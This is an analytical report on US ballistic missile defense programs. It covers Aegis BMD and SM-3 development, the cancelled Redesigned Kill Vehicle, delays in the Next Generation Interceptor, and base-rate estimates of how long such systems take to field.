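THAAD's combat hit rate is not publicly known. Globes reports a claimed success rate of about 90 percent, but that figure covers drones as well as ballistic missiles, and THAAD does not shoot at drones, so it must describe the combined defenses. Replacing the interceptors could take three to eight years, at about $12.7 million each.

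## How long did Aegis ballistic missile defense take to reach ships, and then to improve?

The first Navy ships able to shoot down ballistic missiles entered service in 2005, about 15 years after the first funded study. THAAD began a year earlier and reached its first unit in 2008. The Navy had an advantage because its cruisers and destroyers already carried most of its system. They had Aegis, a combat system with a powerful radar that had defended ships against aircraft since 1983. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025), the Navy can convert an Aegis ship to missile defense by changing its computers and software and arming it with new interceptors.

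The main interceptor, the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), also reused the first two stages of an older air-defense missile, the SM-2 Block IV, for which engineers had already developed a booster and an upgraded launcher. In the Arleigh Burke Association's *Why Did Aegis BMD Succeed* (2019), people close to the program recalled that the fleet was mature enough to improve with "just computer program changes."

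Engineers still had to develop the upper half of the missile: a third-stage rocket motor, a nosecone, and a kill vehicle that works above the atmosphere. These parts caused most of the delays.

### Experiments on an older missile

The Navy considered ballistic missile defense for Aegis in 1965 but dropped the idea because ballistic missiles did not threaten its ships. *AEGIS LEAP Intercept* (Kimmel 2004), a report on the project's completion, dates the modern effort from 1990, when the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers gave the Navy $5 million for studies. In January 1991, the cruiser Mobile Bay happened to track an Iraqi Scud missile with its Aegis radar while in the Persian Gulf. Navy officials showed the recordings around Washington to argue that their ships could defend against ballistic missiles.

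The Strategic Defense Initiative already had a small kill vehicle called LEAP (Light Exoatmospheric Projectile). In 1992 its director approved a plan to launch LEAP from a ship on a Terrier, an older Navy air-defense missile. Flights in September 1992 and September 1993 showed that a Terrier could reach space and release a dummy kill vehicle. The plan had three more flights, with an intercept attempt only on the last. Officials were short of money and wanted to go faster, so in October 1993 they dropped the last flight and turned the other two into intercept attempts.

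Both intercept attempts in March 1995 missed. On the first, two software errors sent the missile toward a random point behind it, near the ship that had fired it. The kill vehicle detected the target from 136 km away but had far too little fuel to reach it. On the second, the kill vehicle's battery failed and it passed 170 meters from the target. Four days before the first miss, outside reviewers had warned that engineers were patching the software without enough testing. They had also criticized the loss of the practice flight, but found no compelling reason to postpone.

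Navy briefers said afterwards that the experiments had met 42 of 43 objectives, all except hitting the target. The Navy could not try again because it retired its last Terrier cruiser three days after the second miss.

### The first Aegis interceptor

The Pentagon then asked a panel chaired by Larry Welch, who later led the "rush to failure" review of THAAD, how to continue. The fastest way to a successful intercept was to put the existing kill vehicle on a newer missile and steer it with tracking data from outside the ship. The panel advised against this in October 1995 because the kill vehicle burned toxic liquid fuel that would endanger sailors, and because engineers would have to discard much of the work. It recommended a new missile that Aegis itself would track and guide, even though this would delay the first intercept test by 13 months.

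In February 1996 the Pentagon approved $604 million over five years for a five-flight demonstration, with the first intercept due in fiscal 2000. Although the money did not cover a weapon, the managers kept the test missile as close as they could to one that ships would carry, and planned to add functions later through software. THAAD's managers had also wanted test missiles they could deploy, so this choice alone does not explain why the Navy did better.

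Congress added money every year, and the planned date for the first intercept moved up to September 1999. It happened in January 2002, 28 months later than that. Kimmel describes four main causes of delay:

- In September 1997 the first test missile destroyed itself soon after launch. A connector in the old SM-2 steering section had broken, which left a fin stuck at 17 degrees. The next flight was two years later.
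- The third-stage motor failed a series of ground tests between 1997 and 1999, including one in which the case burned through.
- In July 2000 a cable connection broke off a data message as the missile left its launcher, and the navigation software locked up.
- The kill vehicle's steering thrusters, which now burned solid fuel, cracked, leaked or switched at the wrong time in ground tests from 1999 to 2002.

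The thrusters were the hardest problem. Engineers could not fix them in time, so MDA flew the kill vehicle using only its low-pressure setting, which limited it to smaller corrections. It still hit the target on January 25, 2002. A hit was not a formal objective of that flight, partly because managers wanted to keep expectations low. Two more hits followed in June and November.

These tests were easier than combat. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Analysis of the Aegis-LEAP Interceptor for Navy Theater-Wide* (2002), the target in the first test was considerably larger than the warhead of a North Korean Nodong missile, which made the target easier for the ship's radar to detect. Kimmel acknowledges that planners chose flight paths that made the targets as visible as possible. The Navy first hit a warhead that had separated from its rocket in November 2005.

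### From demonstration to patrols

In 1999 the Pentagon set fiscal 2007 as the goal for equipping the first unit. It had enough money to meet that goal with either THAAD or the Navy system, but not both, and it planned to choose between them in November 2000. Navy officials opposed the November 2000 date because THAAD would have flown many more intercept tests by then, and the Pentagon set that date aside.

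President Bush's December 2002 fielding order included interceptors at sea as well as in Alaska. The Navy started with tracking, which needed no new missile. When GMD began operating in 2004, Aegis ships in the Sea of Japan were ready to track a North Korean launch and pass the data to GMD's command center. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, ships able to shoot as well as track followed in 2005.

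| Event | Date | Years since the first study |
|---|---|---|
| First funded study | 1990 | 0 |
| Funding for an Aegis interceptor | February 1996 | 6 |
| First intercept | January 2002 | 12 |
| Fielding order | December 2002 | 12 to 13 |
| First tracking patrols | 2004 | 14 |
| First ships able to intercept | 2005 | 15 |
| First use against an enemy missile | April 2024 | 34 |

The first ships able to intercept ballistic missiles were ready about nine years after the program received its main funding, three years after the first hit, and two to three years after the order. This was roughly two years ahead of the 1999 goal, though the ships had only a few interceptors.

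Having existing ships helped the Navy expand missile defense more than it helped field the first interceptor, because nobody could fire an SM-3 until its new parts worked. After that, the Navy could convert ships it already had, while the Army had to buy a radar, launchers and control equipment for every THAAD battery. According to the Missile Defense Agency, by about 2006 the Navy had 11 destroyers that could track long-range missiles and seven ships that could intercept shorter-range ones. It had 49 ships with some missile defense capability by December 2023 and planned to have 69 by fiscal 2030.

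### Each new missile took years

The Navy has fielded three main versions of the SM-3 since the early test missiles:

| Version | Start | First intercept | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block IA | Part of the program funded in 1996 | June 2006 | 2005 or 2006 |
| Block IB | Before October 2009 | May 2012 | 2014 |
| Block IIA | 2006 | February 2017 | 2021 |

MDA says the Block IA reached ships in 2005. That is probably too early, since the intercept tests that year used its predecessor, the Block I. The Block IA first flew against a target in June 2006, and that test was the program's seventh success in eight attempts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The one failure, in June 2003, resulted from another malfunction of the kill vehicle's thrusters. The same fault caused a Japanese ship's Block IA to miss in November 2008.

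The Block IB has new thrusters and a seeker that sees in two infrared wavelengths, which helps it tell a warhead from debris. The ship's software for the new missile was ready for simulated engagements in October 2009. In the missile's first flight, in September 2011, the third-stage motor, which burns in two pulses with a pause between them, failed around the second pulse. Rear Admiral Joseph Horn, who ran the program, said that for the next test "we took the delay out and never fired the second pulse." In that test, in May 2012, the missile hit its target. The Navy had already certified the ship software, because the new thrusters had worked well in the failed flight.

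After the first failure, the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis BMD The Way Ahead* (December 2011) still gave 2013 as the date for the Block IB's initial operational capability. The missile entered service in 2014, before engineers had finished repairing it. The third-stage motor had failed again in fiscal 2013, probably on the second of two missiles fired that September, after the first had hit the target. DOT&E said the two failures reduced its certainty about the missile's reliability, and MDA redesigned the motor's nozzle. Sailors flight-tested the new nozzle in May 2016 to support a request for more production (ASDNews 2016), and MDA gathered test evidence for the full production decision until 2018. The repairs continued for about as long as the missile had taken to get from its first simulated engagement to its first ship.

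The Block IIA is closer to a new missile than an upgrade. It grew out of Japan's alarm at a North Korean rocket that flew over the country in August 1998. The US and Japanese governments agreed in 1999 to study an interceptor together, each spending no more than $36 million, and CSIS dates the development program to 2006. Japan took charge of the nosecone and the second- and third-stage motors. Earlier SM-3s narrow to 13.5 inches above the booster, while the Block IIA is 21 inches wide along its whole length, so it holds more fuel, flies faster and carries a larger kill vehicle.

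MDA planned to deploy the SM-3 Block IIA from 2018. The interceptor hit a target in its first intercept test, in February 2017, then missed twice. An operator's mistake diverted it away from the target in June 2017, and a device that arms and fires the missile's propulsion most likely caused the January 2018 miss. Defense Daily's *MDA Succeeds In Fourth SM-3 IIA Intercept After Two Failures* reported a successful test that October. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks transferred 11 Block IIAs from the research program to the Navy in May 2021 for possible deployment, 15 years after development began. The upgrade therefore took as long as putting the first interceptor on ships. It could use the existing launcher and Aegis system, but the wider missile needed new motors and a new kill vehicle.

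### An ICBM as the target

Aegis ships were meant to stop missiles with shorter ranges than ICBMs. In 2017 Congress told the Pentagon to test by the end of 2020 whether the Block IIA interceptor could also stop a simple ICBM. The pandemic delayed the test from May to November 16, 2020, when the destroyer John Finn, hundreds of miles east of Hawaii, used a Block IIA to destroy a target launched from Kwajalein.

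The ship fired before its own radar had picked up the target, using data from satellites and other sensors relayed by a command center in Colorado. MDA's director, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, said sensor coverage of the ocean was so thin that the missile started with more uncertainty about the target's position than in any other test. He said it also had to steer harder than any missile before it. The test was evidence that the missile could do more than earlier tests had shown.

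GAO nevertheless described the conditions as "highly favorable." The target was simple, it was not an operational test, and the crew could position the ship for the best chance of a hit. In wartime the ship would also need a permanent connection to the homeland defense network, which it did not have. GAO concluded that the Block IIA needed more development for this role, and MDA planned an upgraded version.

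Hill expected a test against a more complex ICBM target within a couple of years. DOT&E's list of fiscal 2025 tests includes no such test, and the office still names GMD as the only weapon that defends the American homeland against ICBMs. The Navy would also have to decide whether it can spare destroyers to wait off the West Coast.

### The same system on land

Existing ships can be converted to missile defense quickly, but they cannot do their other work while they wait for a launch. This is already a problem in the regions Aegis was designed to defend. In 2018 the Navy's top officer, Admiral John Richardson, complained that six of his cruisers and destroyers were each confined to "a tiny little box" of sea, where they had to stay to have a chance of intercepting a missile. Another 18 ships were preparing to relieve them, according to a press report that the Congressional Research Service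 quotes.

One solution is to put Aegis ashore. In 2009 the Obama administration announced two land sites, one in Romania by 2015 and one in Poland by 2018, to defend Europe against missiles from countries such as Iran. Each site has a building much like the upper part of an Aegis ship, with the same kind of radar and 24 SM-3s in launchers adapted from the ships' launchers.

| Milestone | Romania | Poland |
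|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2009 | 2009 |
| Construction began | 2013 | May 2016 |
| Planned date | 2015 | 2018 |
| Ready for use | May 2016 | December 2023 |
| Years from announcement | About 7 | About 14 |

Romania's site was less than a year late. MDA had tested the land version in Hawaii in December 2015, and the Block IB it fired hit its target.

Poland's Aegis Ashore site was about five years late. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delay to the construction contractor's performance, and MDA officials told GAO in 2023 that they knew of no technical risks. The cost rose 12 percent, partly because engineers and guards were paid to stay on. The table uses the date of the Navy's formal acceptance. MDA had declared the site technically capable in September 2023, NATO declared it ready for its mission in July 2024, and it officially opened in November 2024, so the completion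 date varies by up to 14 months depending on which event is used.

The Polish case shows that a proven weapon may do little to speed up fielding when another task takes longest. The Navy has since tried to hand over both sites, arguing that sailors belong at sea, but as of 2021 no other service had agreed to take them. Japan cancelled its own two planned land sites in June 2020 because of rising costs and technical concerns. It is building two more Aegis ships instead, due in 2028 and 2029.

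### The Guam test

A single land site like Romania's would not work well on Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with major military bases, because the hills block a radar's view. In March 2022 MDA proposed spreading the equipment around the island and linking Aegis to the Army's Patriot and THAAD, using mostly existing systems to meet a 2026 deadline.

The first intercept from Guam came in December 2024. 256 Today's *Missile Defense Agency ballistic missile intercept test in Guam called success* reports that the Aegis Guam System fired a Block IIA interceptor and hit a medium-range target dropped from an aircraft off the coast. A new radar, the AN/TPY-6, tracked the target from soon after launch until the hit, the first time it had done so with a live ballistic missile.

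The test involved one ballistic missile and an early version of the Aegis part. The full system is supposed to defend against cruise and hypersonic missiles as well, from every direction, using several services' equipment at once. DOT&E said in its fiscal 2025 report that officials were still working out how to test the whole system and were significantly short of the resources to do it. MDA has proposed up to two flight tests or tracking exercises a year on Guam for ten years, well beyond the 2026 deadline.

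### Hits and misses

By August 2021 the Missile Defense Agency had counted 44 successes in 55 Aegis intercept attempts. SM-3s accounted for 36 of those successes in 45 attempts. The table sorts them by version and adds five later hits: one in fiscal 2022, two in October 2023, and one each in February and December 2024.

| SM-3 version | Hits to August 2021 | Hits including later tests |
|---|---|---|
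| Block 0 (early test version) | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Block I | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Block IA | 14 of 17 | 16 of 19 |
| Block IB | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Block IIA | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Version not stated | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 36 of 45 | 41 of 50 |

Sources disagree on a few entries. The Missile Defense Agency's tally lists the September 2011 failure as a Block IA, but its program page lists that flight as the first for the Block IB. A later list based on the agency's record includes a Block IA miss on February 1, 2018, which is probably a second entry for the Block IIA failure of the day before. The table omits that entry and two 2015 tests in which the target malfunctioned and the crew did not fire.

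Two of the nine failures were operators' mistakes. The other seven began in the missile's thrusters, seeker, rocket motor, sensors or switches. MDA did not attribute any of them to a fault in the ship's radar or launcher. THAAD's early tests were similar, with a reliable radar and an unreliable interceptor. This pattern supports the view that using equipment the Navy had operated for years made Aegis more reliable as well as saving time, although the ships' crews and software also had time to mature between tests.

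Aegis ships defend against missiles near the end of their flight with interceptors that explode close to the target. The Navy was developing one in a separate program, Navy Area, until the Pentagon cancelled it in December 2001. The Navy later adapted the SM-2 Block IV, which hit all four of its targets between 2006 and 2015, and then the SM-6, which had four hits in six attempts by August 2021 and has had at least two more hits since.

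According to DOT&E, Aegis ships have shown that they can hit ballistic missiles in midcourse with the SM-3, including missiles whose warheads separate in complicated ways, but tests and simulations have not covered every expected type of missile or size of attack. In April 2024, the destroyers Arleigh Burke and Carney fired between four and seven SM-3s at Iranian missiles heading for Israel. The Navy had used the SM-3 outside a test only once before, when it destroyed a failing American satellite in 2008.

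## What happened to the attempts to replace the homeland interceptor?

In 2015 MDA set out to replace the kill vehicle on GMD's interceptors, planning to field the new one by about 2020. The Pentagon cancelled that program in August 2019 with nothing fielded. MDA then began work on a completely new interceptor, which it now expects to deliver in 2030.

### Why the old interceptors needed replacing

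The interceptors that MDA installed from 2004 had a planned service life of 20 years, which the first reached in 2024. GAO noted that year that MDA was already extending the fleet's life. Repairing an aging interceptor also leaves its silo without a working one for months. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), MDA's director, told a House subcommittee that crews have to take the interceptor out, dismantle it in another building and ship its parts back to the manufacturers.

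The interceptor's least reliable part was its hand-built kill vehicle, and MDA started the Redesigned Kill Vehicle program after test failures in 2010 and 2013.

The missiles that GMD has to stop are also becoming more complex. Each interceptor carries one kill vehicle, so it can destroy at most one object. If crews fired two interceptors at every warhead or convincing decoy, 22 objects would use up all 44 interceptors.

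### A new kill vehicle by 2020

According to SpaceNews, MDA planned to introduce the Redesigned Kill Vehicle around 2020 and a vehicle able to attack several objects about five years later. In January 2016 Vice Admiral James Syring, then MDA's director, said he planned a first flight in 2018 and an intercept test in 2019. SpaceNews reported that he called this "a very quick schedule" but promised to put rigor ahead of hard deadlines.

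MDA took charge of the design. It decided against a full competition and merged several contractors' concepts into one kill vehicle. To save money, it chose commercial parts and components from the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, because it considered them mature.

These parts were unproven in 2015, unlike the ships' radars that the Aegis program had reused successfully. The Block IIA did not attempt an intercept until February 2017.

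As Defense News (2020) reported, experts inside and outside the government warned about the design over roughly ten years. GAO traced the warnings in its July 2020 audit:

- **May 2010.** Specialists from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory briefed the Block IIA's contractor on specific performance risks.
- **June 2015.** MDA's engineering directorate had tried several times to enforce requirements that would have forced a redesign of the Block IIA. The agency waived them because a redesign at that stage would have cost too much money and time.
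- **November 2015.** Managers of the Redesigned Kill Vehicle rated the same risks as highly likely to occur, with major consequences. They expected to change the design later or seek waivers of their own.
- **March 2017.** At the preliminary design review, managers concluded that they could remove almost all of the risk. A member of the review panel warned that the schedule left too little time to recover if they were wrong.
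- **October 2018.** Early test data on the parts showed significant risk, and MDA postponed the critical design review, which settles the final design, to fiscal 2021.

The Pentagon classifies the details of the risks. GAO later described the tests that MDA added to avoid a repeat as "survivability testing", so the problem was probably that the parts might fail under the conditions of a real attack.

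The panel member who had given the warning in 2017 became under secretary of defense for research and engineering in February 2018. The under secretary ordered MDA to stop work in May 2019 and decided in August, with the deputy defense secretary's agreement, to end the program.

MDA denies neglecting the warnings. It told GAO in October 2020 that it had actively managed the risks, checked the parts against the requirements and identified design changes until it was clear that the contractor could not solve the problems. GAO replied that MDA had selected components with known risks and approved how the contractor complied with the requirements. The dates support GAO's account, because MDA knew of a likely and serious fault in 2015 but did not run the critical parts tests until after the preliminary design review in 2017.

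### How speeding up made it later

The Pentagon's cost-assessment office had advised MDA to develop alternative designs for some components until it knew the main design worked. MDA refused because this would lengthen development and probably delay the first deliveries.

In 2017 MDA tried to go faster still. The original plan had tied production decisions to flight tests. After North Korea's missile advances, MDA overlapped development with production and cut flight testing, which removed that safeguard, as GAO told Congress in March 2020. MDA also raised the initial order from 8 kill vehicles to 20. GAO's audit shows how the estimates grew:

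| Plan | Estimated cost of development and initial production | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | $0.87 billion | 6.5 years |
| Acceleration, 2017 | $2.30 billion | 8.75 years |
| Remediation, 2019 | $2.91 billion | 10.75 years |

The cost more than tripled in four years, and the plan meant to accelerate the work was more than two years longer than the plan it replaced. GAO calculated that the larger order accounted for less than 15 percent of the total cost increase. Design rework, early purchases of materials, attempts to recover the schedule and a large increase in staff added $612 million and about two years.

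By March 2019, fielding was expected around 2025 at the soonest, according to Breaking Defense (2019). Rear Admiral Jon Hill, then MDA's deputy director, told reporters, "We've got to take a look at the whole design." When the program ended five months later, MDA had spent $1.21 billion, $340 million more than its first estimate for the whole effort, which included eight finished kill vehicles.

The cancellation affected other programs too. The under secretary asked whether the Block IIA had the same fault, which helped delay that missile's initial production decision from December 2018 to October 2019. GMD was also short of spare interceptors for flight tests.

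### A whole new interceptor

MDA sent industry a draft request for proposals for the Next Generation Interceptor on August 23, 2019, the same month as the cancellation. The new program replaces the rocket as well as the kill vehicle. Each interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so the program combines the two steps MDA had planned in 2015.

MDA changed its approach in three ways. It hired two companies to compete, required them to finish testing critical parts before the preliminary design review, and planned to make two successful intercepts before starting production. MDA had first proposed starting production after a single flight without an intercept, but it revised the plan after consulting DOT&E's staff. Both companies finished the parts tests in time.

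MDA had hoped to award the contracts in July 2020 but did not award them to Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman until 2021. US Northern Command, which operates GMD, wanted the first interceptors in fiscal 2028 or sooner. Both companies promised to deliver them in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 (July to September 2027).

The Pentagon's cost-assessment office estimated that designing, building and operating the first 20 interceptors would cost more than $17 billion, or at least $850 million each, although the total includes development and test missiles. In the first three years, contract costs rose by hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the companies took steps to protect the schedule. Program officials told GAO that they could not keep accepting higher costs to protect it.

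### Six years or eight and a half?

When GAO examined the schedule in June 2024, the program was still meeting its early goals. MDA planned to begin flight tests about six years after the 2021 contracts. In 2019, before the Pentagon had settled its strategy for the program, MDA had estimated that this would take about eight and a half years. A federally funded study that year found that similar programs typically took about seven years, and in 2021 the cost-assessment office warned that the schedule was too short.

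MDA justified the six-year schedule mainly by pointing to competition and financial incentives. GMD officials told GAO that the Pentagon saw eight and a half years as a figure for the companies to beat, and the companies could earn incentive fees for good technical and schedule performance. MDA also told Congress in December 2020 that the technical risk was low to moderate, citing earlier work on the technology, a strategy of building prototypes early, and the thoroughness of the companies' plans. The Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the risk as high that same month and again in 2022.

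Some early evidence supported MDA's view. Both companies kept the program fully staffed, which MDA officials said many defense programs fail to do, and they held their preliminary design reviews in September 2023 and January 2024. But these reviews come before the stage at which most programs run into trouble. MDA also had permission to order materials for eight test interceptors from each company before the designs were final. GAO warned that a problem discovered late could force the companies to redo work on interceptors already in production.

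GAO was also concerned that the simulations MDA planned to rely on did not represent the hardest intercepts. The Pentagon rejected four of GAO's five recommendations. It has since acted on all of them, according to GAO, and MDA has roughly tripled its planned budget for modeling and simulation over five years.

### The competition ends early

MDA chose Lockheed Martin on April 15, 2024 (Judson, 2024, *Lockheed chosen to build new homeland missile defense interceptor*). It had planned to keep both companies in the competition until the critical design review in fiscal 2025. MDA wrote in its budget documents that the preliminary reviews had given it enough confidence to choose, but Collins attributed the timing to "funding decisions and priorities", according to Defense News.

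MDA's early choice of one company ended the competition that was supposed to keep the program fast. Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year* links the later delays to that choice. Collins has said that the rocket motor would have been the main risk whichever company MDA picked. That may be true, but keeping a second company would at least have given MDA an alternative design.

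### The motor

Collins told lawmakers on April 30, 2025 that the program was 18 months behind. Trimble's *MDA Admits To 18-Month Delay For MIRV-Killing Interceptor Program* attributes the delay to a new solid rocket motor and supply disruptions. Collins also mentioned problems with the sensors and the unit that measures the interceptor's motion. A year later, he still said that difficulty producing the motor had delayed the program most. Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) dates the April 30 testimony to 2026, but Defense News had already reported the delay in August 2025.

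MDA and Lockheed Martin are now developing a second source for the first-stage motor, the same remedy GMD's contractor tried when its first booster ran late.

In August 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that the second-stage motor case had passed a burst test, which checks how much internal pressure the case can withstand (Singsit 2026, *Lockheed Martin completes burst test of NGI's second-stage motor case*). On August 10 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that L3Harris, which makes the motor, had fired it successfully in a vacuum chamber that imitates conditions in low orbit. Engineers measured its thrust, its internal pressure and how steadily it burned.

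In April, Collins expected a burst test and a second-stage firing within the month. If these are the tests he meant, they came more than three months late, but he described the ones he expected as "development" tests and may have meant an earlier round.

Collins gave the House this schedule in April 2026:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Critical design review of the complete interceptor | Late 2026 |
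| Experimental flight of two kill vehicles | 2028 |
| Start of low-rate production | 2028 |
| First two flights of the complete interceptor | 2029 |
| First delivery | 2030 |

In August Lockheed Martin still expected to pass the design review by the end of the year, but by early December neither the company nor MDA had announced that the review had happened. Even a review in December would be more than a year later than MDA planned in 2024.

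Lockheed Martin now promises "fielding by 2030". That could mean before 2030 begins, but Collins's "in 2030" fits the test schedule better. It also fits an 18-month delay, since MDA's previous goal was an initial capability no later than September 2028, and 18 months after that is March 2030. In August 2025 the company was looking for ways to recover some of the lost time, possibly with money from Golden Dome, but a year later the date had not changed.

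### Who has been right

The six-year plan put the first flight in about 2027, counting from the 2021 contracts, but Collins's schedule has no flight before 2028. The interval from contract to first flight will be about seven years if the experimental flight of the kill vehicles counts, which is the typical figure in the federally funded study. It will be about eight if only a complete interceptor counts, which is closer to MDA's own 2019 estimate. Either way, the plan was too short, as the cost analysts said in 2021. Nothing has flown yet, so the interval could still grow.

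Delivery in 2030 also leaves little time for setbacks. In 2024 the program needed three successful intercept tests within two years before it could field the interceptor, a pace GMD has never achieved. If that rule still applies, one failure in 2029 could easily push delivery past 2030. Collins also expects low-rate production to begin in 2028, a year before the complete interceptor first flies. If he meant production of the whole interceptor and not only its motors, MDA has given up its plan to make two intercepts before starting production, and is again overlapping development with production.

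The program is officially on time, but only after what amounts to a rebaseline. Collins told the House that MDA had "replanned" it and that the key milestones had stayed on schedule since then. GAO left the program out of its 2026 assessment of major weapons because it had no long-term cost and schedule baselines to measure against.

### Fifteen years

The United States will have taken about 15 years to field a replacement if the 2030 date holds, counting from the start of the Redesigned Kill Vehicle program in 2015. That program, since cancelled, accounts for four of those years. The other 11 run from the first request to industry for the Next Generation Interceptor, and MDA took more than a year after that request to award contracts.

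The count combines two different products, because the first program would have put a single kill vehicle on the old rocket. Starting the count with the Capability Enhancement-II in 2005 would make it 25 years, but MDA did field that kill vehicle.

At a U.S. House hearing after the cancellation, one speaker put the loss at $1.2 billion and a 10-year delay. The delay is now exactly 10 years, measured from the original date of 2020. Boeing finished 20 new silos at Fort Greely in 2025, but the interceptors for them are still at least three years away.

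## What do the timelines add up to as a base rate?

A base rate is the time that comparable past programs took, used as a starting estimate for a new one. The record for missile defense is small. Four of the five programs in this table fielded something, while Nike-Zeus stopped after its first intercepts.

| Program | Concept date | Development start | First successful intercept | Deployment decision | First fielding | Operational capability |
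|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike-Zeus | March 1955 | February 1957 | July or December 1962 | September 1961, reversed within four months | Never | Never |
| Safeguard | March 1955 or January 1963 | January 1963 | August 1970 | September 1967 | September 1974 | April 1975 |
| THAAD | January 1989 | September 1992 | June 1999 | No clear date | May 2008 | 2012 or 2013 |
| Aegis | 1990 | February 1996 | January 2002 | December 2002 | 2005 | 2005 |
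| GMD | 1996 | April 1997 | October 1999 | December 2002 | September 2004 | September 2004 |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Safeguard's concept date could be the start of either the Bell study or Nike-X, and its deployment decision is the order for Sentinel, its predecessor. The fielding date for Aegis is when the first ships were able to shoot, not when tracking patrols began. THAAD has no clear deployment decision because the prototype Congress demanded in the 1990s never received its interceptors.

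### Three intervals

The next table gives the years from each starting point to first fielding. Where only a year is known, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Program | From concept | From development start | From deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMD | 8.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Aegis | 15.0 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| THAAD | 19.3 | 15.7 | No clear date |
| Range | 8.2 to 19.5 | 7.4 to 15.7 | 1.8 to 7.0 |
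| Median | 17.2 | 10.6 | 2.5 |

With four programs, the median is the average of the middle two. From concept, those are Aegis and THAAD, and (15.0 + 19.3) ÷ 2 is about 17.2 years. From the start of development, they are Aegis and Safeguard, and (9.4 + 11.7) ÷ 2 is about 10.6 years. Only three programs have a deployment decision, so the median from that point is the Aegis figure.

The median time from concept to fielding depends heavily on how Safeguard is counted. If its clock starts in 1963, Safeguard took 11.7 years and the median falls to 13.4. But Nike-Zeus then becomes a separate program that never fielded anything, and leaving it out makes the record look faster than it was. Counting Nike-Zeus as slower than all the others gives five cases and a median of 15.0 years. The defensible answers therefore run from about 13 to 17 years.

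The choice of end point matters less. Counting to operational capability adds more than four years to THAAD's timeline but changes the median times from concept and from development start by less than half a year.

The median of 2.5 years from decision to fielding is the least reliable of the three. GMD and Aegis had both hit targets before President Bush gave the order, while Safeguard's interceptors were almost three years away from their first hit when Defense Secretary McNamara announced Sentinel. The sample also leaves out later orders to expand existing systems. The 14 extra GMD interceptors took 4.7 years from order to completion, and the land-based Aegis sites in Romania and Poland took 6.7 and 14.2. Adding those three orders raises the median from 2.5 years to 5.7. Their times run to completion rather than to the first equipment delivered, which makes them look a little slower, but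 the increase shows how much a median of three programs can move.

### How this compares with other weapons

The closest outside comparison is the 2019 Institute for Defense Analyses study, which found an average of about seven years from authorization to proceed to a first intercept or readiness for a first launch. The Pentagon's research office sponsored the study while deciding what to do about the troubled Redesigned Kill Vehicle. According to GAO, the study covered 38 cases: 7 strategic systems, 24 military satellites and 7 tactical kill vehicles.

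The missile defense programs fit that average fairly well. From development start to first successful intercept, GMD took 2.5 years, Nike-Zeus 5.4 (counting the July 1962 test), Aegis 5.9, THAAD 6.8 and Safeguard 7.6. GMD's figure is short because engineers had been working on its kill vehicle before the program office existed. Two Army experiments from the 1980s also come close to the average. CSIS dates the Homing Overlay Experiment task force to 1977 and its first hit to June 1984, about seven years later. Its successor, ERIS, received its first funding in 1984 and hit a target in January 1991.

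The five programs' timelines have a standard deviation of about two years, compared with one year in the study. The study's average may also represent satellites better than interceptors, since 24 of its 38 programs were satellites.

The four fielded programs took 3.4 to 8.9 years to go from first intercept to fielding, with a median of 4.5. Part of that gap is the time it takes to run more tests. GAO found that GMD had averaged one intercept test every 1.73 years, and at that pace three tests take about three and a half years from first to last. Adding the 4.5-year median to the study's seven years from go-ahead to first intercept gives 11.5 years from go-ahead to fielding.

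The Pentagon's most expensive weapons of all kinds take about as long. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average time for a major program to deliver a capability at just over 12 years. It counts from program start to initial operational capability. The assessment breaks the 75 major programs down like this:

| Status | Programs | Average time from start to initial capability |
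|---|---|---|
| Already reached initial capability | 43 | 132 months (11.0 years) |
| Not yet there, with a planned date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years) |
| No date reported, or date classified | 15 | Unknown |

The average for the first two groups, weighted by size, is about 137 months, or 11.4 years ((43 × 132 + 17 × 149) ÷ 60). The "over 12 years" in the summary therefore probably describes the unfinished programs, whose dates are forecasts. GAO expects the average to rise because it excludes six programs that have not yet set a new date, most of them after long delays.

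The 12-year figure is the average length of a program, including the time its managers planned for, but it is easily mistaken for the average delay. The web address of a Military Times (2026) article describes American weapons as 12 years behind schedule, although the article itself quotes GAO correctly. Delays are usually shorter than that, though they can be serious. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*, which uses the figure correctly, reports that 13 of the Navy's newest destroyers are 55 months behind.

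GAO's average has the same weakness as the missile defense medians because it leaves out cancelled programs, which have no delivery time. Three programs reported that they had been terminated or were about to be. The Army's M-10 Booker armored vehicle had been in development for over seven years, the Navy's Constellation frigate for over five, and the GPS satellite control system for over 13, at a cost of more than $7 billion.

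The Pentagon also has a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes or equipment that it can field within five years. Its record suggests that a short deadline is a poor guide to how long a program will take. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were mature when it joined, reached full-rate production within five years. But the program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines is now expected to take 14 years from joining the faster route to its first capability.

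The estimated time from development start to fielding or first capability is 10.6 years for missile defense, 11.4 years for major weapons in general, and 11.5 years when the median wait after a first intercept is added to the figure from the Institute's study. The agreement is partly luck, because the three estimates use different end points and the last uses data from the missile defense record. But GAO's 11.4-year average is close to independent evidence, because its individual program assessments cover the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force and none of the Missile Defense Agency's programs.

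### Programs that fielded nothing

The medians so far cover only systems that reached the field. Nike-Zeus and five other efforts received substantial funding but were never fielded.

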